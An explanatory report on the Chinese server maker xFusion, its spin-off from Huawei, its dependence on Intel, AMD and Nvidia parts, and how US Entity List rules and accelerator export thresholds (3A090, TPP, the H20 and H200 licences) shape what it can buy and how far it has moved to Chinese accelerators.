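# xFusion's dependence on US chips under export controls on AI accelerators

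## How xFusion left Huawei and which American parts its servers need

xFusion Digital Technologies is a Chinese server manufacturer with its headquarters in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. It dates from 2021, when Huawei gave up its x86 server business, that is, its business in servers whose main processor uses the instruction set of Intel and AMD chips. US sanctions had made those processors hard for Huawei to buy, and Henan state investors took the business over. By 2025 xFusion had annual revenue of 58.2 billion yuan and shipped more servers in China than any company except Inspur, according to 融中财经's *800亿，河南史上最大IPO来了* (2026), a profile in the Chinese financial press that cites the research firm IDC. AI servers, which hold several accelerators (the chips that do the bulk arithmetic of training and running AI models), brought in 29.6 billion yuan of that. General-purpose servers,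 which rely on ordinary processors alone, brought in 26.3 billion.

xFusion buys the chips that do the computing in these machines. Some come from Intel and Nvidia, and since 2022 US rules have limited which accelerators any company in China may buy. Others come from Chinese designers, including Huawei itself. How heavily xFusion leans on the American ones is harder to establish than its size or its history, partly because "depends" can mean several different things, and partly because press accounts of its 2026 prospectus give the suppliers' shares without their names.

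### What a server maker buys and what it adds

A server is a computer that sits in a rack and does work for other computers over a network. Its main processor, or CPU, runs the operating system and most programs. Memory holds the data in use, network cards connect the server to other machines, and a small management chip monitors temperature, power and faults. An AI server adds accelerators, usually GPUs, with fast links between them and much more cooling.

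高 (2026), in *离开华为5年飙出600亿，河南押中的独角兽要上市了*, compares the CPU and GPU to an engine and the server to the finished car. In this account, xFusion buys chips from Nvidia, Intel and Chinese makers, designs the mainboard, power delivery and interconnects, then assembles and delivers the server. Two servers with the same GPU can deliver different amounts of useful computing, depending on how the board routes signals, how fast the chips exchange data and whether the power stays steady under load. Heat has become one of the hardest problems because denser clusters concentrate more of it in less space. xFusion's FusionPoD puts server nodes, power, networking and liquid cooling into one cabinet, and sliding a node into place connects its electricity, network and coolant at the same time.

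xFusion has also worked on some of the smaller chips. 每日经济新闻's *河南算力型IPO！超聚变冲刺创业板，安全原生与国产化并行，筑牢算力基础设施自主底座* (2026), a promotional article that draws on the prospectus, credits the company and a Chinese chip firm with a domestic management chip based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. It lists smart network cards, high-performance clock chips and server power supplies as further joint projects. So foreign supply was a concern well beyond the processor socket, though the article gives no figures for how many machines carry the new parts.

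Direct materials made up about 98% of xFusion's main-business cost in 2025, by 高's reading of the prospectus, and GPUs, memory and other core components accounted for most of it. At that year's gross margin of 8.58%, xFusion spent roughly 90 of every 100 yuan of sales on parts. 中金在线's *华为系算力巨头超聚变创业板IPO* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment portal, puts CPUs, GPUs and similar components at 70–90% of costs for the server industry and describes the supply side as highly reliant on overseas manufacturers. That range is a broad estimate for the industry, not xFusion specifically, but it is consistent with the company's figures.

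### The Entity List and the sale of 2021

Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods to anyone on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. A listing can cover basic network chips as well as advanced accelerators. For one Chinese entity, a Federal Register notice requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, with a presumption of denial.

Commerce put Huawei on the list in May 2019, and enforcement continues. In June 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $36 million settlement with the German manufacturer Bosch over shipments of foreign-made goods to Huawei. US jurisdiction can therefore apply to a product that never passed through the United States.

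Huawei had sold servers since 2002 and ran two lines by the time of the sanctions. One used Intel's x86 processors. The other used Huawei's own chips: Kunpeng, a general-purpose processor based on the Arm instruction set, and Ascend, an AI accelerator. The listing hurt the x86 line most because Huawei could not replace Intel's chips with its own and still sell the same machine. Xu Zhijun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, publicly acknowledged in 2021 that the x86 business was in difficulty, according to 融中财经. A Bloomberg report from that year, republished by the South African site TechCentral, noted that x86 servers were not a core business for Huawei, which ran its cloud on Kunpeng machines. Huawei chose to put its resources into the processors it controlled rather than keep the x86 line and hope for chips.

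The x86 business was still worth buying. When it split from Huawei, it had the third-largest share of the Chinese server market, at 11.2%, and revenue of around 10 billion yuan. Bloomberg's sources named several interested parties, including the electronics manufacturer Huaqin and an asset manager for Hubei province, and said a Henan state company was in the lead. They could not give a more precise price than "billions of yuan".

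The transfer took about four months. In August 2021 Henan investors set up a holding company, Henan Chaojuneng Technology, whose largest shareholder was a fund the province had created solely for this investment. xFusion was founded in September, and Huawei moved the x86 team, patents, products and customer relationships into it. In November Huawei gave up all its shares. The first server came off the Zhengzhou production line after 55 days.

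The buyers could not know whether American suppliers would resume selling chips to xFusion, but they had one encouraging precedent. Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand to a consortium led by the Shenzhen government a year earlier, and Honor said the separation had let it resume business with major suppliers because the restrictions on Huawei did not apply to it. xFusion's sales passed 10 billion yuan in 2022, its first full year, which suggests that it too was able to resume business with major suppliers. Henan also bore much of the financial risk. Chaojuneng lent xFusion 3 billion yuan in 2022 and forgave 2.25 billion of it the following February, according to 高.

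xFusion is no longer a Huawei subsidiary, but it still has ties to the company. On its support site, xFusion tells users that it has taken over Huawei's x86 servers and that this "does not mean that xFusion is related to Huawei." That is right in terms of shareholding. However, much of the senior management came from Huawei, and 王 (2026), in *超聚变递交创业板IPO招股书 拟募资80亿元投向算力领域*, reports that xFusion acquired three Huawei-related software copyrights. xFusion is also a top-tier partner for Huawei's Ascend chips and ships more Ascend products than any other partner, by both value and volume.

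### Ownership and the Shenzhen listing

Chaojuneng remains xFusion's controlling shareholder with 31.38%, and Henan's state-assets regulator has ultimate control. China Mobile's investment arm holds 13.76% and an employee shareholding vehicle 7.98%. The only foreign shareholder, ECH of the United Arab Emirates, has 4.54%. xFusion has 53 shareholders in all, and many of the others are state funds.

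Reuters reported in January 2026 that xFusion had hired the broker Citic Securities to prepare a public offering. On 22 May, the Shenzhen exchange accepted xFusion's application to list on ChiNext, its board for growth companies. The exchange asked the company 13 questions over three rounds, some of them about the independence of its business. The listing committee cleared xFusion on 12 November. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI server maker xFusion clears review for $1.5b Shenzhen IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the committee asked whether growth could last given, among other things, the concentration of customers and suppliers. xFusion plans to raise 8 billion yuan, about half of it for new computing products and most of the rest for a manufacturing park and working capital.

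### Restrictions on buyers and controls on items

The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers, while item controls restrict sales of particular products to particular destinations, whether or not the buyer is on any list. Huawei needed a licence for an ordinary Intel server processor because it was on the Entity List, but an unlisted Chinese company could generally buy the same chip for ordinary commercial use without one. A seller needs permission to ship an Nvidia accelerator above the US performance thresholds to China, even if the customer has a clean record.

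Henan's 2021 purchase of the server business freed it from the restrictions tied to Huawei's place on the US Entity List. The sale did not affect export controls on accelerators, which depend on the chip rather than on who owns the buyer. Washington introduced the main accelerator controls in October 2022, eleven months after Huawei sold the business, and another change of owner within China would not exempt xFusion from them.

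The sale also did not permanently protect xFusion from being put on the export blacklist itself, since Commerce has already listed other server makers. It listed Sugon in 2019 for building supercomputers that the Chinese military used, according to Freifeld's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. It listed Inspur, the market leader, in 2023. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries, some of which had helped get around the restrictions on their parent, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. They were among 80 additions that BIS announced in *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

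A company's dealings with Huawei can themselves be a reason to list it. Freifeld notes that the same batch included companies that Commerce accused of selling to suppliers of listed parties, including Huawei. xFusion's case is only loosely similar, because its best-documented trade with Huawei is as a customer that builds Huawei's Ascend chips into its own servers.

The two kinds of restriction can also overlap. In November 2026 Commerce listed Megaspeed and six affiliates over fears that they were diverting advanced accelerators to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the companies might still be able to get less powerful chips. If so, a listed buyer may be barred from getting some products but not others.

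In January 2026, Reuters described xFusion as a spin-off of "US-blacklisted" Huawei. That description does not establish whether xFusion itself is blacklisted, which can be determined only by checking the blacklist in force on the day of a shipment. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies restricts the Defense Department's own contracting and does not by itself create a licence requirement for chips.

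Being added to the US Entity List would hurt xFusion, but Inspur's experience suggests the company could survive it. Inspur, which is already on the list, still had 31.3% of China's x86 server market in 2025, against xFusion's 12.7%, according to IDC figures reported by 中金在线. Those figures don't show how Inspur got its processors or at what cost, and BIS alleges that it obtained some American hardware illegally.

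### Three senses of dependence

xFusion's "dependence on US chips" could mean the share of its purchases that goes on them, the difficulty of replacing them, or the power of US officials to stop the next shipment. A part can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A clock chip may cost very little, but a missing one can delay a whole server. An expensive processor may be easy to buy today without a licence, but that could change if the Commerce Department blacklists the customer.

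Intel and AMD processors probably make up a large share of xFusion's purchases, but nobody outside the company can put a number on it. General-purpose servers made up 45% of revenue in 2025, and the processor is among the most expensive parts in them. AI servers also need main processors to feed data to the accelerators. But xFusion's range includes Arm servers as well as x86 ones, so not every server can be counted as an Intel or AMD sale. 高 names Intel among the company's suppliers and mentions AMD only as the other main source of x86 processors, so the split between them is unknown.

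Replacing an Intel processor with an AMD one mostly means changing hardware. Existing software still runs because the instruction set is the same, but the sockets differ, so the server maker has to design another board. Being able to switch protects xFusion against a shortage at one supplier but not against US export controls, since both companies are American. Moving to Kunpeng takes more work for the customer, who needs Arm versions of every program and must test them again. This is much harder for a bank with twenty years of x86 software than for an internet company that compiles its own code.

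Whether an ordinary processor needs a licence depends mainly on who is buying it. As long as xFusion stays off the Entity List, it can still buy most server CPUs for normal commercial customers. A listing like the one in the Federal Register notice would immediately require a licence for all of them, as well as for US-controlled network chips and spare parts. This kind of restriction ended Huawei's x86 business, and it would affect most of xFusion's catalogue.

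Nvidia accelerators make up much of the cost of any server that contains them. In 2025, xFusion's average AI server sold for about ten times as much as its average general-purpose server, and accelerators are the obvious reason for most of the gap. But some of those AI servers contain Ascend chips, so xFusion's AI server revenue is only an upper limit on its revenue from servers with Nvidia chips, and the actual figure may be much lower.

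Nvidia's GPUs are also harder to replace. Developers write AI software using Nvidia's programming tools, and a model that runs well on an Nvidia GPU must be adapted to run well on another chip. Switching also changes the links between chips, which requires a different board and often a different cabinet. 高 thinks xFusion's realistic course is to support more kinds of chip and improve its cooling, power and interconnects, since it is in no position to make GPUs itself. That would reduce its reliance on any one chip designer, but it would still buy the most valuable part of the machine from another company.

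An item-based export control can cut xFusion off from an Nvidia product overnight without any finding against the company, because the licence requirement depends on the chip's performance and on China being the destination. Adding xFusion to the Entity List would impose further restrictions.

xFusion's model names are little help in sorting the American products from the rest. The company kept Huawei's FusionServer and KunLun brands. 高 pictures a FusionServer 5288 V7 without giving its processor, and 融中财经 reports that the V8 series led the world in SPEC benchmark results for integer speed, floating-point speed and energy efficiency in April 2025, again with no chip named. SPEC scores depend heavily on the processor, so whoever designed that chip deserves a good part of the credit. FusionPoD describes a cabinet, and cabinets of this kind can house more than one sort of chip.

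### What the supplier figures show

xFusion's five largest suppliers accounted for more than 70% of its purchases in 2025, and the largest alone for 38.01%. 中金在线 puts the top-five share at above 72% throughout 2023–2025. If so, the other four supplied about 34% between them, or eight to nine percent each on average. One relationship towers over the rest.

Neither 高 nor 中金在线 names the supplier behind the 38.01%. It could be Nvidia, but Huawei is at least as plausible, given xFusion's rank among Ascend partners. It could also be a memory manufacturer or a distributor. Purchase ledgers list the company that sent the invoice, which may be a Chinese trading company selling a chip that Intel designed.

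xFusion's payment terms suggest that its core suppliers have more bargaining power than it does. It told investors that these suppliers want to be paid quickly while some customers take longer to pay, according to *超聚变冲刺年内创业板最大IPO* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 北京商报. Together with heavy stockpiling, this produced an operating cash outflow of 15.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Inventories, mostly raw materials and goods already shipped, reached 35.7 billion yuan at the end of June, more than xFusion's cost of sales for the half-year. The company says it builds stock according to expected demand, scarcity and price. A stockpile would also give it time to adjust if a licence rule changed, but how much time depends on which chips are in it.

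xFusion can also depend on chips that its customers supply. Its top five customers provided about 55% of revenue in 2025, and three of them provided 46.69%. 高 reports that some of the big customers are also suppliers, which provide core components for their own orders and then buy the finished servers. An internet group might, for instance, secure accelerators itself and have xFusion build servers around them. xFusion would then not buy from the chip designer, but it would lose the order if the customer could no longer get the chips. This dependence could be substantial, since internet companies made up 58% of revenue in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, but no published figure separates orders with customer-supplied parts from the others.

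The concentration figures show that xFusion relies on a handful of sellers, but they give almost no indication of the American share. The 98% for materials covers memory, metal and cables as well as processors, from every country. Even a full list of supplier names would not be quite enough to determine which parts US export controls cover, because US rules can reach goods made abroad, as the Bosch case shows. A part from a German or Taiwanese seller may therefore need an American licence when the buyer is on the Entity List.

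## How US rules decide which accelerators xFusion can buy

BIS decides which accelerators need a licence for China mostly by calculation. An exporter multiplies a few numbers from the chip's data sheet and compares the result with a threshold. BIS has changed the thresholds or the licensing terms several times since October 2022, and each change altered what Nvidia could sell to xFusion and other Chinese server makers.

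### October 2022: speed and links together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the US control list for chips that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to ordinary memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800.

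Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation puts different number formats on one scale. An accelerator can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a bare count would make the same chip look twice as fast at 8 bits. Under the formula, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both come to 4,800. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding the gains some chips get from skipping zeros in the data.

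Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to its data sheet. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, only 4% over the threshold of 4,800. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for link speed. The H100 version for large AI servers does about 989 trillion operations and has 900-gigabyte-per-second links, so it was well above both thresholds. Both chips therefore needed a licence for export to China, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

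Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. They kept the 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. 3A090 covered only chips that met both the processing-speed and link-speed thresholds, so neither chip needed a licence.

For about a year, a Chinese server maker could buy the A800, and later the H800, and offer its customers nearly the same arithmetic speed as before. The slower links between these chips mainly delayed the training of large models, which is spread over hundreds or thousands of chips that keep exchanging intermediate results. A model that fits on one chip hardly uses the links.

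### October 2023: total processing performance and density

Under the 2022 rule, a chip with slow enough data links was exempt from control, however fast it calculated. BIS dropped this transfer-rate condition a year later. Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency's explanation that chips below the 2022 parameters were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put two measures in its place. Total processing performance, or TPP, is close to the old speed formula:

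TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets usually count those as two operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area, the area in square millimetres of its logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

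The thresholds form two tiers:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS also set a density limit to stop buyers from assembling many small data-centre chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4 and all four would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten before each part fell below the 1,600 TPP minimum. BIS left out some chips not meant for data centres, including certain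 high-end gaming chips.

The table shows the results of both tests, based on Nvidia's published speeds and commonly cited die areas. The H20's die is assumed to be the same size as the H100's.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
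| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for China. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold. The second test in 3A090.b restricts chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9, so this test doesn't restrict it either, though it would have if the chip had the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia was in effect selling a very large chip with about 15% of the H100's computing speed.

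Nvidia didn't have to slow the H20's links, though, because BIS no longer measured link speed. The H20 has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100 and somewhat faster memory. Memory speed matters a lot when a trained model generates text, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters. So the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a much better one for running models. From November 2023, a Chinese server maker could no longer buy the A800 and H800 without a licence, and the H20 became the main Nvidia data-centre chip it could order without one.

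### From the H20 licence to the end of H200 shipments

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not change its published thresholds for total processing performance (TPP), so a chip could fall below them and still need a licence.

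BIS reversed its position in August and approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The report raises doubts about the payment's legality, because the US Constitution forbids export taxes and a separate statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. Chinese server makers could buy the H20 again, but only through licensed sales, and Beijing was by then discouraging companies from buying it.

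President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US share this time was 25%, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed, has full-speed links, and has more and faster memory than the H100. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

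The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies for this review, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips far exceed these limits.

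The applicant also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Exports must not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity away from chips for US users.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The final recipient must screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

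BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

These terms suit a cloud company better than a server maker. The new policy covers exports from the United States to users in China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for shipments from third countries and transfers inside China, and US rules count a change of end user as a transfer. If xFusion bought H200s for its warehouse and found a customer afterwards, the sale could need a second licence, which BIS would normally refuse. To avoid this, xFusion would have to order the chips for a customer already named in the licence. This is an inference from the rule, since xFusion has not published any licence.

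The supply then stopped in November 2026. On the 17th, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and H200, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) names the H200. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the latest quarter and left China's data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the announcement put the future of the licensing deal between Washington and Beijing in doubt.

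US policy in late 2026 might therefore allow a Chinese server maker's customers to get an H200, but the server maker has no new ones coming from Nvidia. AMD's MI325X also remains eligible for review, but that does not mean AMD has a licence and chips to deliver.

It is hard to tell how much of this history shows up in xFusion's accounts. Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China for about four months of 2025, but xFusion's AI server revenue for that year also includes Ascend machines. The total therefore doesn't show whether Nvidia chips kept arriving or xFusion managed without them.

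### Finished servers and ordinary processors

The export controls also cover servers that contain controlled chips. The 2022 rule created an entry, 4A090, for computers and electronic assemblies that contain 3A090 chips. In 2023 BIS added matching sub-entries to nine other categories, because some servers are classified under other headings, such as encryption equipment. xFusion therefore could not avoid the chip rule by importing another manufacturer's H100 server instead of the bare H100.

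The 2022 rule requires a licence for transfers within China as well as for exports to it. On a literal reading, this could cover a server that xFusion built from stockpiled A800s and sold to a new user after November 2023, even though the chips had arrived without a licence. No public breakdown shows whether xFusion's stockpile includes such chips. Exporters must write the classification of 3A090 chips, and of computers that contain them, on the commercial invoice, so buyers can see what they are getting.

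Ordinary Intel and AMD processors face much looser controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed chips that do 8 trillion operations per second or more, including CPUs, under entry 3A991 unless a stricter entry applies. That entry requires a licence for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for a normal commercial sale to China.

Every modern server processor is fast enough to fall under a separate restriction on sales to military users. BIS also requires licences for many items that go into a Chinese supercomputer, so a processor that xFusion can buy freely for a bank's server may need a licence when the customer is a national computing centre. CPUs are not exempt from 3A090 either. Recent server processors have units for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, so the exporter has to work out the TPP of a large one as it would for a GPU.

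### The Singapore company and the Malaysian plant

xFusion does its international business through a Singapore company, XFUSION INTERNATIONAL PTE. LTD. Caproasia's *China AI & Computing Infrastructure Giant xFusion Plans IPO in 2026* describes Singapore as the headquarters and mentions a supply centre in Penang, Malaysia, designed for 200,000 servers a year. Neither location gives xFusion a way round the accelerator controls. BIS looks at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and xFusion's is in Henan. A Hong Kong subsidiary would not help either, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

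Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to send an H200 to a user in China case by case, but it presumes denial if the chip is going to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia. xFusion would therefore have a better chance of building a licensed H200 server in Zhengzhou than at its Malaysian factory in Penang, which it uses for foreign customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, but exempts companies with a US parent. This adds significant restrictions for xFusion's customers in those countries but few for xFusion's own plant, which already needed a licence because of its Chinese parent.

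The same rule covers data centres in any country that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach it. Centres that already rent out more than that have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, though there is an exception for the recommendation systems of shops and social networks.

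xFusion already serves the customers most exposed to this. DIGITIMES traced $292 million in exports of xFusion's servers and components in 2025, up from $224 million in 2024. It linked the shipments sent to Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines with Chinese cloud companies building data centres abroad. Other main destinations include Brazil, Mexico, Kenya and Tanzania. Contract manufacturers in Malaysia do the final assembly of many models, using parts from China.

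Exports on this scale equal less than 4% of xFusion's 2025 revenue, so losing them all would do limited damage. The servers whose prices DIGITIMES tracked are mostly general-purpose compact rack models. The November rule does not cover such a server if it has ordinary processors and no controlled accelerator, and the rule is too recent to have affected any published export figures.

xFusion's public position is that it follows all of these laws. The Singapore company's page on this, xFusion's *Trade Compliance*, commits it to the export-control and sanctions rules of the United Nations, China, the United States and the European Union. It describes specialist teams that track legal changes across purchasing, research, sales and service, and employees sign a commitment every year. This is a policy statement. It names no chip that xFusion declined to buy and no order that it turned away.

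### The suspended rule on affiliates

On 30 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to unlisted companies that listed parties own by 50% or more. Until then, a subsidiary counted as a separate legal person, and the restrictions generally did not apply to it unless BIS listed it too.

The expansion of end-user controls to affiliates was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of the trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES, in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), interpreted the extra two months as a sign that the truce was holding.

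Based on the published shareholdings, the rule would probably not apply to xFusion if it came back into force. It would apply only if listed parties together held at least 50% of the company. Huawei no longer has a stake, and Chaojuneng and China Mobile's investment arm together hold only about 45%. Being certain would require checking every shareholder and its owners against the list.

xFusion's customers may have more to worry about. If a listed company owns half of a customer, the return of the rule would mean that xFusion needed a licence to supply it with a server containing US-controlled parts, including an ordinary Intel processor. xFusion sells mainly to internet companies, and nothing it has published shows how many of its buyers have owners on the list.

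## How far xFusion has moved to Chinese accelerators

At the end of July 2026, servers built on Chinese chips made up nearly three quarters of xFusion's outstanding orders by value. Those servers may still contain American chips, because a Huawei accelerator can be used alongside an Intel processor. After replacing an Nvidia accelerator with a Chinese one, xFusion still has to deal separately with the processor, the management chip and the software. It has taken steps on all three, with quite different results.

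### Replacing the parts one at a time

xFusion has gone furthest with the accelerator. 融中财经 ranks it first among Huawei's Ascend partners, though 每日经济新闻 puts it more cautiously "among the leaders". The latter's promotional article also credits the company with adapting and testing several Chinese computing chips and helping to bring them into use on the scale of a million units. It gives no dates or chip names for that figure, which may include much smaller chips than accelerators.

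xFusion also designs racks that can take chips from different makers. DoNews' *从超聚变，看服务器行业的“生死局”* (2026), a commentary on the server industry, describes one liquid-cooled rack that houses both x86 and Ascend machines. This is useful in China because Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other chip designers have different requirements for power, cooling and connectors. 每经网's *通用服务器起家，AI服务器收入过半* (2026), another promotional article based on the prospectus, describes a cable backplane that works with mainstream Chinese and foreign GPUs, and a larger rack design for more than 600 GPU modules. A compatible rack saves xFusion from redesigning the cabinet for each supplier. It doesn't let a customer pull out an Nvidia card, push in an Ascend one and carry on with the same program.

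A server with Chinese accelerators can still use an American main processor. Huawei has sold its Atlas 800 training server, which uses Ascend accelerators, with either its own Kunpeng processors or Intel's. No published figure shows which processors go into xFusion's Ascend machines. An "x86" label doesn't show that a processor is American, since the Chinese company Hygon makes x86 processors with technology it licensed from AMD.

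The management chip that xFusion developed with a Chinese partner checks the server's firmware for tampering at startup and supports China's national encryption standards. Using a Chinese chip for this job improves control over security and supply, but it reduces dependence on the United States less than it might seem to, because the leading maker of these chips, ASPEED, is Taiwanese.

Software takes the most work for each new customer. AI models rely on operators, small routines for steps such as multiplying matrices, and developers have tuned many of these for Nvidia's CUDA tools. Moving a model to Ascend means using Huawei's equivalent, CANN, replacing any missing or slow operators, and checking that the model still gives accurate answers. 每经网 reports that xFusion has a library for this and has handled more than 500 model-tuning problems across more than 200 projects, which suggests that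 customers still need engineers for each migration. xFusion also says its software can halve the memory that mainstream models use on Chinese AI chips, but 每日经济新闻 reports this without naming the chip or the model, or giving the effect on speed and accuracy.

### What the 73% order share measures

xFusion had orders worth 30.113 billion yuan at the end of July 2026. Servers based on "domestic chip systems" made up 73.31% and AI servers 73.70%, as 融中财经 reports. The article doesn't define the phrase. It could require a Chinese processor and a Chinese accelerator, or only one of them. If an Ascend server with two Intel processors counts, its whole price goes into the domestic share, including the money that goes to Intel.

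The two percentages add up to 147.01%, so at least 47.01% of the order book must be for AI servers that also count as domestic-chip servers. That is 14.2 billion yuan, or 64% of AI server orders, and the true share could be over 99%. At most 8.0 billion yuan of AI server orders fell outside the domestic category. If domestic AI servers use Chinese accelerators, most of xFusion's AI server orders had moved away from Nvidia by last summer.

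xFusion's reported orders don't capture all its later sales, though. It counts only contracts with a fixed quantity and price, and leaves out framework agreements until the customer places an order, according to 钛媒体's *超聚变：预计未来下游客户仍将保持持续旺盛的服务器采购需求*, a summary of xFusion's July 2026 reply to the Shenzhen exchange. It had 22.685 billion yuan of orders at the end of 2025 and expected to deliver most of them within a year. Its revenue in the next six months was 37.3 billion yuan. Even if xFusion delivered all those orders by the end of June, at least 14.6 billion yuan of that revenue came from orders it hadn't yet counted at the end of 2025.

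An order book also over-represents whatever takes longest to deliver. Suppose xFusion receives equal orders each month for domestic-chip servers and other servers, and delivers the domestic ones after six months and the others after two. Its order book will then contain six months of domestic orders and two months of the rest, so domestic-chip servers will make up 75% of the order book but only half of sales.

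Long waits for Chinese chips are plausible. In 第一财经's *国产算力芯片爆单 智算超级工程获批* (2026), a manager at a state power-engineering group said orders for Chinese chips had exceeded supply and delivery might take a year. The 73.31% is therefore good evidence of what customers wanted in July, but weaker evidence of what xFusion was shipping.

xFusion was probably still ahead of the Chinese market in shifting to domestic servers. Chinese customers spent 145.29 billion yuan on domestic servers in 2025, up 68.4% from 2024, and xFusion was the largest seller. Domestic servers made up roughly a quarter of the whole Chinese server market at the year's exchange rate. The comparison is loose because the market figures cover sales in 2025 and may be based on a different definition of "domestic".

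### Why the average AI server got cheaper

xFusion's AI server revenue grew from 6.3 billion yuan in 2023 to 22.5 billion in 2024, according to 中金在线's *14.2%之外，超聚变创业板IPO即将上会* (2026). What happened next is harder to interpret, because the number of machines and the price of each moved in opposite directions.

| AI servers | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 22.5 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
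| Units sold | not published | about 38,500 | about 46,000 |
| Average price (yuan) | not published | 770,000 | 430,000 |
| Gross profit (billion yuan) | 2.68 | 1.94 | about 1.8–2.2 |
| Gross margin | 11.93% | 6.55% | about 9–11% |

The 2025 unit count is revenue divided by average price. The 2026 profit and margin are estimates based on xFusion's total gross profit minus the profit on general-purpose servers, assuming a margin of 0–40% on its small remaining businesses.

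xFusion attributes the 44% fall in average price mainly to shipping more products with a basic configuration. That could be the whole explanation. If a full machine still cost 770,000 yuan and a basic one cost 200,000, a mix of 40% full machines and 60% basic ones would average about 430,000. xFusion would then have sold about 18,500 full machines in six months, close to its 2025 pace, and added some 27,500 basic ones. The 200,000 is an assumption, but it shows that the average can fall this far without any model getting cheaper.

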